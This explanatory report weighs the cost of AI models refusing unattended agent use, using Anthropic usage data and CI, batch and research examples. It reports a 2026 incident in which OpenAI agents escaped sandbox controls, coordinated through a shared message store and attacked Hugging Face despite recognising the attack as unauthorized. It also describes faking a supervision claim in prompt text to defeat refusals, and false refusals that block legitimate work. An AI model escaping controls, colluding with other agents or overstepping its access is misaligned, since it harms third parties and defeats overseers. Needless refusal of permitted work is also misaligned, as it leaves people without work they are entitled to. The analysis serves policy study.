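# The cost of AI models that refuse autonomous use, and the incentive to break a joint restriction

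## What does it mean for a model to refuse autonomous use?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result and chooses again. Autonomous use means running an agent without a person who approves or watches each action. Companies run agents autonomously to test software, process large batches of records and continue research overnight. The practice worries people who study the risks of AI, because an agent that goes wrong can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

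Developers could limit autonomous use by training models to refuse it. Such a model would still answer questions and help a programmer at the keyboard, but it would not work through a long job alone. A model can have trouble telling dangerous jobs from routine ones while it works, so a refusal broad enough to stop an agent from breaking into a server may also stop one from renaming ten thousand files. A customer who loses that automation may switch to a developer that still sells it.

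### How an agent runs

Suppose a programmer at a small firm changes some code late in the evening and goes home. The firm automatically builds and tests its software each time the code changes, a practice called continuous integration (CI). At two in the morning a test fails, and the CI system starts an agent with instructions to find and repair the fault.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the instruction and the error log. The model replies with a request to open a certain file, and the harness opens the file and sends back the contents along with everything that came before. The model then replies with an edit, which the harness applies before it reruns the tests and returns the result. After a dozen rounds the tests pass, the model's reply contains no further request, and the harness ends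 the loop and leaves the repair for the programmer to read. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this loop in one line of code: `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`.

Nobody was there to answer questions while the job ran. A job like this, which a schedule, an event or another program starts with no person present, is called an unattended run. The harness could instead have stopped before the edit and shown a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. The repair would then have waited until morning.

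### Where a limit can sit

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Several parties could have prevented this. The model's developer could have made it follow the user's wishes more reliably. The deployer, which builds the product around the model, could have blocked every action that lacked explicit approval. The user could have kept the authority to spend money, and the airline could have required a human to consent to the sale.

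A limit on autonomous use can similarly be part of the model's training, the harness, or the provider's terms and access controls.

A refusal trained into a model stays with it in any harness, including those its developer has never seen. But the model's only evidence of whether anyone is watching is the text it receives, and the harness supplies that text, so a customer could add a line claiming that an engineer is reading along. Further training can also weaken or remove the refusal, which matters most for open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and retrain.

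The harness is better placed than the model to detect autonomous use. It can record what started the job, count steps, stop the loop or show a permission prompt. But a customer who writes its own harness can leave these checks out.

The provider, the company that serves the model over the internet, can forbid unattended runs in its contract and back the rule with access controls such as account checks, usage caps or a list of approved customers. This stops working once someone has downloaded the model's parameters, because they can then run it without an account that the provider could close.

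### Why anyone proposes a limit

The broadest argument comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that lacks one of them is easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, while a highly capable general model that only answers questions still relies on people to act. A system with all three, at or above the level of top human experts, could replace people wholesale, and he argues that people could not reliably control it because nobody can predict the range of things a general system will do.

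Aguirre's remedies are mostly legal. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm regardless of fault, and would need government approval before training. Caps on computing power would back up both rules. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system is "passive", meaning that it has very little ability to carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification". A built-in refusal might help a system qualify, although Aguirre does not propose one by name, but a refusal that a customer could remove through prompting or training would fail the test. In a footnote, he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests either training "myopic" systems with a limited ability to plan or engineering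 "oracle" systems that avoid action-oriented questions. The oracle is the closest he comes to proposing a model that refuses.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, object to autonomy more directly. They define five levels of autonomy and argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control.

| Level | What the model controls | Who is in control |
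|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the flow of the program | The person |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The person settles how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The person settles what functions do, the system how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the loop continues, and with which step | The person settles which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
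| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | The system |

Risk rises with autonomy partly because an early mistake by a multi-step agent affects every later step, whereas a simple processor's mistake affects only one answer. Another reason is that someone who hijacks an agent can make it send out confidential information, then use that information to find the next victim. The paper concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and it favors semi-autonomous systems that leave a person some control.

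The paper's evidence is a review of products, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted by the values at stake. It does not count accidents at each level, so it is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its steepness. The scale is also hard to turn into a rule, because the table and the prose define the highest level differently, and neither definition depends on whether a person is watching. The last row of the table covers any model that creates and executes new code, which the agent in the CI example does as soon as it writes a small script to reproduce the fault. The prose reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A restriction based on the table would forbid much ordinary programming, while one based on the prose would allow it inside a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the code can reach.

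In July 2026, OpenAI's sandboxes failed while the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had reduced safeguards, and controls were meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around those controls, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and for 198 of the 898 tasks no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research,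 two AI safety research groups, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. No person directed the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and, among other measures, delayed some of its training runs.

A limit on autonomous use should prevent this harm, but the incident gives little reason to rely on trained refusal alone. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". A developer that can train a model to refuse can also reduce those refusals, and it has a reason to if it tests its models for dangerous abilities. A restriction that covered only what developers sell would have missed these runs, because OpenAI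 was using the models itself.

### How strict a restriction could be

The strictest version is a blanket refusal, in which the model declines every unattended job, including a repair at two in the morning. Under this rule, no one has to argue over which jobs are dangerous, but the model must still judge from text whether a person is present.

Under step-by-step approval, the model waits for a person to approve each action, even opening its first file. This is the deployer's safeguard in the cheesecake story, where a quick look at the ticket price would have been enough. But a person who has to approve several hundred file edits in a day may stop checking them.

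A threshold refusal applies only above some level of capability, duration or risk. Aguirre bases his thresholds on capability, so a limited personal assistant can be both general and autonomous without falling under his strictest rules, because it is not expert enough. Autonomy alone would now be a poor threshold. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. His example of a model that falls short is GPT-4, from 2023. Current coding agents easily meet his definition, so a threshold based on it would work almost like a blanket refusal.

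A model could accept or decline each job based on its duration or risk. A time limit would have stopped some of the July agents, which were still working days after they had found the correct answer to their task, but it would also stop a harmless research run that needs a weekend. A risk limit would depend on what the agent touches, such as passwords, payments or other people's computers. This limit is the most closely tied to the actual harm, but a model can recognise a risk and still proceed. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued.

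### What a refusal would cost

The most obvious effect of a refusal is that some work doesn't get done, such as a repair or an experiment. A firm that still wants the work done can pay someone to supervise the model. Either way, the firm loses some of the benefits that Shavit and colleagues list for agents. In their example, the user gives one high-level instruction, and the system writes the code, runs it, assesses the result and revises it. Without that, the user has to spend time on each step and can run only as many jobs as they can watch.

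False refusals are a separate cost. A false refusal is a refusal of a job that the restriction was meant to allow, so which refusals count as false depends on how strict the restriction is. If a blanket rule stops a test pipeline, the rule has worked as written and the loss counts as stopped work. But the model makes a false refusal if it turns away a programmer who is at the keyboard because nothing in the text shows that she is there. Under a threshold rule, stopping the test pipeline would usually be a false refusal too.

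The fourth cost is lost business, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a small example of how a false refusal can cause it. To reconstruct the July attack, the company's staff needed AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. They advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. This is one firm's account of one emergency, and the refusal concerned hacking, not autonomy. Hugging Face also said that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. But the case shows that a false refusal can be enough to make a customer leave if it has a usable substitute.

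When a model refuses autonomous use, customers face stopped work, extra labour and false refusals. The developer loses business, which can go to a rival. Aguirre, writing about a halt to the most advanced systems, thinks it very difficult for any party to stop alone, and wants an agreement with enough verification to assure each side that its rivals are not defecting. The equivalent here would be a joint restriction, a limit on autonomous use that several developers or states agree to apply together. A party would defect by selling or obtaining the restricted use while others still observe the limit.

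How much people would lose if models refused autonomous use is debatable. Aguirre thinks that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of the systems he fears, though he calls slower progress in medicine "a real cost". His estimate does not apply to a blanket refusal, because his scheme would allow limited autonomous assistants and narrow autonomous systems, while such a refusal would stop a general model from doing even the simplest job unattended.

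No leading developer appears to sell a general-purpose model with a blanket refusal of this kind, so there are no sales figures or customer complaints to measure its cost by. The evidence comes from analogies with permission prompts in coding tools, refusals over dangerous subject matter like the one Hugging Face met, and customers who lost access to a model for other reasons.

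## How much AI use runs without a person watching?

If every AI model started refusing autonomous use, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would notice no change, but a company whose agents repair its software overnight would find its tests still failing in the morning. The size of the loss depends on how much AI use runs without a person watching.

No AI company appears to publish a count of unattended runs. The closest figures come from Anthropic's regular studies of how customers use its Claude models. They suggest that refusing all autonomous use would affect somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the work that businesses send to Claude from their own software, and little of what people do in the chat window. The range is wide because Anthropic has to judge from the text that reaches the model, which often doesn't show whether anyone is watching.

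### What counts as automation

Most individuals use Claude by typing into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Businesses can use the API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its replies. A CI system that starts an agent at two in the morning would use the API, since nobody is there to type.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports with data going back to January 2025, covers both. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of transcripts and sort them into five types. Two types count as automation. In "directive" transcripts, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In "feedback loop" transcripts, the user reacts to a result and Claude tries again. The other three types, in which the user works through a task with Claude, learns something from Claude or asks it to check work, count as augmentation.

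In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use of the API, compared with about half of the use on Claude.ai. The chat figures have moved back and forth, as Anthropic (2026) showed in its January report:

| Claude.ai conversations | Automated | Augmented | Directive (part of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 49% | about 47% | 39% |
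| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Anthropic suggests new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively in the autumn. It still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation, though these readings cover less than a year.

Anthropic's 77% is a share of uses, though Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) described it as three quarters of companies using Claude for "full task delegation". A few heavy customers could account for a large part of those uses, so a restriction might stop most of the automated work while leaving most customers unaffected. It might instead stop a little work at almost every company, which is also consistent with the 77%.

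Anthropic (2026) found that automation in API traffic had also "decreased sharply" since then, in a sample from one week in February 2026. Part of the drop may be due to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had grown to a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits one coding job into many small calls, which the index labels as separate tasks, and many of those calls come from programmers sitting at their keyboards. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, and it still describes API workflows as far more likely than chats to be directive. Some plainly automated uses were growing at the same time. Sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API traffic in three months, and so did automated trading and market monitoring.

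### Why automated does not mean unattended

The Economic Index counts some requests as automation that a model refusing autonomous use would still carry out. For example, it counts a request in Claude.ai to translate a letter into French, even though the model uses no tools and takes no series of actions, and the person waits for the reply. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives "translate this document" as its example of a directive request. The same report places translation among the outputs that leave Claude the least autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer.

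The report's example of a feedback loop is even further from an unattended run. A user asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version, which she could only do after reading the first one.

It is harder to tell how much API use runs without a person watching. A shop's website might send each new customer review to Claude for translation, with no one at the shop watching. Each review gets a single reply, so this is not autonomous use in the sense of a series of actions. But a model trained to refuse when nobody is present might refuse to translate the reviews, because nothing in the text shows that someone is there. That would be a false refusal under a rule against autonomous agents. The share of use that a restriction would affect therefore depends partly on how precisely developers can train the refusal.

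The labels can also miss autonomous work. A programmer could spend several rounds refining a plan with Claude and then leave it to run unattended for an hour. The index might count the whole session as augmentation because of the back-and-forth at the start.

The June report shows more clearly how people delegate work, because it compares the same output across products. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in chat or in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of each conversation from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output, and the rest came from differences in what they produced.

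Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, so its users' more frequent choice of Anthropic's most capable models doesn't fully explain the difference. How much people delegate seems to depend more on the harness than on the model. Exposure is therefore hard to judge from a developer's list of models, since the same model can serve a chat user who comments on every paragraph and a Claude Code user who types a single instruction.

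Even a single prompt doesn't prove that the user left. She may have watched the whole draft appear.

### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic can observe Claude Code more closely than it can observe its customers' own agents, because it can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses this access to measure turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

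The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic guesses that a rush of new users changed the mix of users, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

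The rise was smooth, without the jumps at new Anthropic model releases that would be expected if better models alone had caused it. Anthropic therefore thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, present use understates how much work a restriction would eventually prevent, because the restriction would also block work that customers have not yet thought to hand over.

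People also have a good reason to supervise AI models, since their corrections seem to help with longer tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates from November 2025. On the API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in chat the rate would not fall that low until tasks of around 19 hours, and attributed the difference to users correcting the model. These figures are a year old, come from weaker models than today's, and rely on Claude's own judgement of whether it succeeded.

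With experience, Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction.

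On Claude.ai, people who signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude, so experience doesn't lead to more delegation everywhere.

A blanket refusal of autonomous use would still allow automatic approval while the user stayed at her desk. Requiring approval for each step would rule that out and affect nearly all agent use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. At those rates, a user would have to approve roughly forty actions in a typical session. People with more expertise in the task would have more to approve per prompt, because their prompts set off about twelve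 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

All these figures, including the 45-minute turns, come from interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts, so they leave out unattended runs such as the CI repair. In its study of the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic calls the non-interactive use it excluded "a substantial share of activity" but gives no number.

### A low and a high estimate

The best evidence about unattended runs comes from the API half of the autonomy study. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, such as a request to open an error log, and had Claude judge from the text around each call whether a person was involved. Claude found some sign of a person in 73% of the calls.

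Subtracting that from 100% gives the low estimate of about 27% of tool calls with no visible human involvement. The true figure on this measure is probably higher. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no person, but sometimes reported one who wasn't there. For example, a program might send in a customer's message to check it for abuse, and Claude might count the customer as involved even though she isn't supervising anything. Anthropic therefore treats the 73% as an upper bound.

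The 27% figure could still be too high for three reasons. A customer's harness may ask for approvals that don't appear in the text the model receives. Some of the calls come from security tests and simulations rather than real work, although a restriction might stop those too. Counting tool calls also gives long jobs a lot of weight, since a job with two hundred file edits counts at least two hundred times while a short lookup may count once. Longer jobs are probably less closely supervised, so counting jobs instead would probably give a lower share.

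Anthropic also notes that a person may review an agent's work later, without the agent seeing the review. This matters less here because the run itself is still unattended. A blanket refusal would have prevented the two o'clock repair even if a programmer was going to read it at nine.

The high estimate is 77%, based on the assumption that all the automated API use in the September 2025 report ran unattended. This almost certainly overstates the share of API use that a blanket refusal of autonomous agents would block, because it includes one-shot translations and feedback loops with a person in them, and because automation has since fallen sharply in the API data. It would be more accurate if the refusal were so crude that the model turned away nearly every request from a program.

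One estimate counts tool calls and the other counts whole transcripts, so the midpoint between them has no particular meaning. For a refusal that works as intended, the low figure is the better guide because its errors partly cancel out, while the errors in the high figure are large and mostly in the same direction.

Both figures are shares of API use. Multiplying them by the API's share of the total converts them to shares of all use. If, for illustration, half of all use went through the API and a refusal affected no chats, the range would be about 14% to 39%. The real split can't be calculated from Anthropic's samples because, according to The Decoder, Anthropic drew a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million transcripts from the API for the November data.

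A restriction would affect difficult work most. No person was involved in at least 13% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and at least 33% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run). Anthropic's first explanation is that jobs with more steps are harder to supervise step by step.

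A narrower restriction could affect far fewer calls. Claude judged only 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and some of the most autonomous groups scored low for risk. Routine checks that a computer system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. A blanket refusal of autonomous use would stop both. However, these averages can hide rare dangerous jobs, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the riskier actions, such as cryptocurrency trades, actually took place.

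### Who does the exposed work

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the autonomy study, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The most common single task on the API in November 2025 was correcting errors in software, which accounted for one record in ten, so the overnight repair is a typical example. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, had grown to 13% of API transcripts, up three percentage points from August.

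Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of US employment, so a refusal would at first directly affect a small part of the workforce, though many other businesses depend on the software these people maintain. AI use in other jobs is widespread but often light. By February 2026, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. A task counts even if only a few workers have tried using Claude for it, and most of them may have done so in chat, reading every reply.

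All of this describes one company's customers, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. The outside evidence is thinner. In a 2025 survey of practitioners that Anthropic cites, Pan and colleagues found that the agents in regular use tended to be simple and supervised by people. That fits the low estimate better than the high one, but agents have spread quickly since. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. This includes agents of all kinds, but traces of an agent in a project can't be used to tell whether someone was watching when it wrote the code.

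Jellyfish Research has tried to measure autonomy from outside Anthropic by combining Claude Code usage records with productivity data from GitHub. It defines a turn as the series of command-line interactions between one human input and the next. This definition suits a programmer working at a terminal, but it doesn't fit a job that starts on a schedule and ends by itself, because there is no human input at either end.

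The most extreme figures come from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the company's research organizations, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Even if employees spent every working hour watching one agent at a time, five of every six agent hours would go unwatched, and 18 of every 19 in research. These figures cover only interactive agents, so fully autonomous agents would add more unwatched hours.

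An agent hour is not equivalent to a human hour, however. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added up the running time of every agent, including subagents launched by other agents to do part of their work. One instruction can therefore produce many agent hours in an afternoon. Few other companies use agents this heavily, and the researchers warn against applying the results to the wider labor market.

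Still, Anthropic's staff already face the limit that a restriction would impose on everyone. In their interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for new instructions. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce.

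## What happens to an automated job when the model refuses?

When a model refuses a request from a programmer at her keyboard, she reads the reply and tries something else. In an unattended run, the reply goes to another program, which may not distinguish a refusal from a finished job. The cost of the refusal depends on what the job was worth, how else the company could do it, and how long it takes someone to notice.

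No leading developer appears to sell a model that refuses all autonomous use, so the closest evidence is how AI companies' tools handle models' current refusals, which are mostly over dangerous subjects such as hacking. The same software would handle a refusal of autonomous use.

### A refusal in a test pipeline

At the firm whose test fails at two in the morning, the CI service starts a runner after the programmer submits her change. The runner is a temporary computer that downloads the code and works through a list of commands. The first commands build and test the software without using a model. When a test fails, a later command starts the agent without opening the usual interactive session. For Claude Code, that command is `claude -p` followed by the instructions. For OpenAI's Codex, it is `codex exec`, and OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* lists CI and scheduled jobs among the command's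 uses.

The agent may still request permission for an action. If nobody can answer, Anthropic's Claude Code denies the request and continues the run. Customers can add a setting for unattended jobs that removes the model's tool for asking a person questions and, after each denied request, tells the model that nobody can approve it. A model trained to refuse unsupervised work would almost certainly notice that message, so the customers who configure their jobs most carefully might get the most refusals.

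Suppose the model replies politely that it doesn't work without supervision. The reply contains no request to use a tool, so the harness ends the loop just as it would after a successful job.

When a model refuses during an automated job, the next program has to detect the refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes two kinds. If the request is stopped by a safety classifier, a separate program that screens for forbidden content, the response carries a "refusal" label that other software can check. If the model itself declines, the customer receives only ordinary text. A built-in refusal of autonomous use would probably also arrive as ordinary text.

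Even the labelled refusals are easy to miss. They arrive with the code that web services use for success, so a company that only monitors its error rate won't see them. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a result marked "success" can also carry the refusal label. Claude Code returns 0 when a run succeeds and another number when it fails, but Anthropic's instructions for unattended use don't give a number for refusals. OCDevel, which produces a programming podcast, warns that a script can't use this number to detect a refusal.

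A false success does limited harm in the overnight repair. The test is still failing in the morning, so the programmer soon finds out that it wasn't fixed. She goes without the repair and spends a few minutes reading the log.

A false success is worse when the agent's job is to check other people's code. Companies can use Codex to hold back a change until it passes an automated check, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes a setup in which the agent returns its findings in a fixed data format and the pipeline turns them into comments on the code. A refusal written in prose would not fit the format, so the pipeline would probably report an error and could block a harmless change. But if the model refused by returning an empty list of findings, which does fit the format, the change would look clean and could go through without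 a review.

GitHub designed its own agent workflows to catch more of these cases. The agent can't write to the project directly. It submits requests, such as one to open an issue (an entry in the project's list of tasks), and separate jobs carry them out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* has a failure category for an agent that finished without an error but submitted nothing. By default, GitHub opens an issue about the failure, so someone would learn of a refusal even if the agent expressed it only in prose.

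The agent could also respond in ways that hide the refusal. GitHub provides a "no-op" message for runs where nothing needs doing, and its *Monitoring with Projects* describes these messages as a record of runs that intentionally did nothing. If the agent used one to explain its refusal, the job would look unnecessary. Reporting the task as incomplete would be accurate, but GitHub suggests that teams with too many false alarms from scheduled jobs turn off alerts for incomplete tasks, and teams that did so would miss the refusal.

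A developer could prevent most of this confusion by labeling built-in refusals, as Anthropic does for refusals from its classifiers. Customers would have to update their pipelines to check for the label. This would eliminate the false successes, but the test would still be broken.

### Bulk data processing

An insurer might leave an agent to read 100,000 claims overnight and write a category for each into a database. If the restriction includes a time limit and the model reaches it after 60,000 claims, the other 40,000 will have no category, and other programs may start using the database before anyone notices.

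Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already written. GitHub warns that in its own workflows, a failed operation does not reverse the ones that succeeded before it. The insurer can restart the job, but unless it recorded where the agent stopped, the agent will process some claims twice. That is harmless if the agent assigns the same category again, but not if it sends each customer a letter or a payment. A blanket refusal would come before the first claim, so it would stop more work than a time limit but leave less to clean up.

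The insurer could also send each claim to the model as a separate request through a batch service. The model would still answer these single requests if it refused precisely, but it might reject them if it didn't. Anthropic marks a refused request in a batch as "succeeded", so a script that counted successes would report that the model had categorized all 100,000 claims, even if it had refused some. A carelessly written script might also copy the text of a refusal into the category column.

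If the model refuses some kinds of records more than others, the gaps will also distort the totals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges in which students asked three models from 2024 for help during a cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making a system more secure and none of those about analysing logs. Refusals of autonomous use might instead depend on how automated a record looks. For example, the model might refuse a claim that contains only figures more often than one that includes a chat with a customer, because the chat could make the work look supervised.

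Customers may also have to pay for refused requests. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier refuses a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it in some categories, including biology, but not in others, including hacking. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, and Anthropic says to discard that output. Every refusal also counts against the customer's rate limit, which caps how much it can send in a given period.

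A built-in refusal would presumably cost as much as any other text. If each claim is ten pages long and the answer is one word, reading the claim accounts for most of the price, so the insurer would pay nearly as much for a refusal as for an answer. A script that retried every refused claim three times would roughly quadruple the bill for those claims, usually without getting an answer, because the same model tends to refuse again.

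Anthropic automatically sends a refused request to another of its models, which makes today's refusals less disruptive than a refusal of autonomous use would be. Its servers switch models only after a classifier refuses, so a refusal in ordinary text would not trigger the switch. And if Anthropic applied a restriction on autonomous use to all its models, the second model would refuse too.

### Work that passes between systems

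Companies also use agents to connect their other software. For example, when a customer reports a problem through a website, an agent decides whether it is a bug or a billing question, opens a ticket in the company's task tracker and adds a label that sends it to the right team. GitHub's workflows can do this with the task trackers Jira, Linear and Azure DevOps.

If the model opens a ticket and then refuses to continue, the ticket has no label. A team that only looks at labelled tickets won't see it, and may not learn of the problem until the customer complains again. GitHub lets workflow designers make one operation depend on another, so a comment announcing that a repair is ready won't appear if the repair failed. This stops the error from spreading, but someone still has to find the unlabelled ticket.

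Campbell and colleagues worry about the same problem in security work. They argue that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail silently and report that the job is done while leaving a system exposed. They did not test this, since their data consists of single exchanges between a person and a model. However, GitHub has a category for agents that finish with nothing to show, which suggests that this does happen.

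A late result can also be nearly useless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Adobe team that keeps prices and promotions up to date on web pages for more than 90 countries. Agents build and check the pages, and engineers review the finished changes. If the model refused the night before a sale, engineers could build the pages by hand, but some countries' pages might not be ready until the sale was over.

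### Overnight research

Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight to improve its scores on internal tests, according to the same Anthropic announcement. This kind of agent changes some code, runs a test, keeps the change if the score improves, and then chooses what to try next. If each experiment takes half an hour, the agent can run twenty in a ten-hour night.

If the model refused, the researchers could still leave a script running with a fixed list of twenty experiments. The computers would be just as busy, but the script would try the last few ideas on the list even if the first few experiments had shown them to be hopeless. The researchers would lose the ability to choose each experiment based on earlier results, which matters a lot if they are exploring but little if they already know what they want to test.

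Safety researchers would face the same loss. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making AI models behave as intended. A blanket refusal would stop these agents as well as those that try to make models more capable. A narrower rule might not be able to separate the two, because both may train a model and measure how it changes. Anthropic's classifiers already have trouble with a similar distinction. They block requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them.

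Researchers who study agents' behavior also need them to run unattended. For Anthropic's announcement, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the material they read, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. A model that refused to start would pass every test, but the testers would learn nothing about how it would behave if a customer trained the refusal away.

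Developers could exempt their own researchers. OpenAI did something similar when it reduced its models' refusals for the July hacking tests. Outside researchers would need a developer's permission, so refusals would probably disrupt their work more. The exemption would also bring back some of the danger, since agents in those tests attacked Hugging Face.

### Calculating the loss

A company's loss from refusals can be written as:

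Loss = number of runs × (value of a run − value of the next-best method)

Both values are net of the cost of the work. Suppose the small firm's agent repairs 100 failed tests a month. Each repair is worth $50 to the firm and costs $2 in model fees, so each run has a value of $48. The table uses invented figures to show how the loss changes with the next-best method.

| Next-best method | Worth of the result | Cost | Value | Loss per run | Loss per month |
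|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that can do the same job | $50 | $0 | $50 | −$2 | −$200 |
| A model that does not refuse but fails more often | $45 | $2 | $43 | $5 | $500 |
| A programmer | $50 | $40 | $10 | $38 | $3,800 |
| Leaving the test broken | $0 | $0 | $0 | $48 | $4,800 |

If the model refused, the firm would use the best method still available. A script could handle few of the repairs, so if only one developer restricted its models, the firm would switch to another developer's model and lose $500 a month. If every developer followed the restriction, the firm would have to pay the programmer and lose $3,800 a month. A joint restriction that every developer follows therefore costs customers more than a restriction by one developer, so a developer that broke it would have more to offer them.

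If a model refuses a job that a script can do, the company loses little, because the script produces the same result, usually for less money. GitHub advises customers to use ordinary scripts for building and testing software, and agents for tasks that need interpretation, such as investigating why a test failed. If every model refused to run unattended, a company that follows this advice would keep its test pipeline but lose the investigations and repairs that agents had handled.

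People sometimes give an agent a job that a script could do because writing an instruction is quicker than writing a script. A model that refuses autonomous use could still write the script while a programmer was at her desk, and the script could then run all night. Someone who wants to rename ten thousand files would lose a few minutes the first time and almost no time after that.

A model is harder to replace when the work needs judgement. A programmer can do the work, but costs more and usually isn't available at night. Another model that is nearly as capable can take over, but the company must first connect it to its systems and check its work. Hugging Face's staff switched models in July when commercial models refused to help them reconstruct the attack.

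The formula applies once the company notices the refusal and switches to the next-best method. Until then, the company gets nothing from the job, so it loses the full $48 per run, and it may also have a half-finished database to repair.

### What the automation is worth

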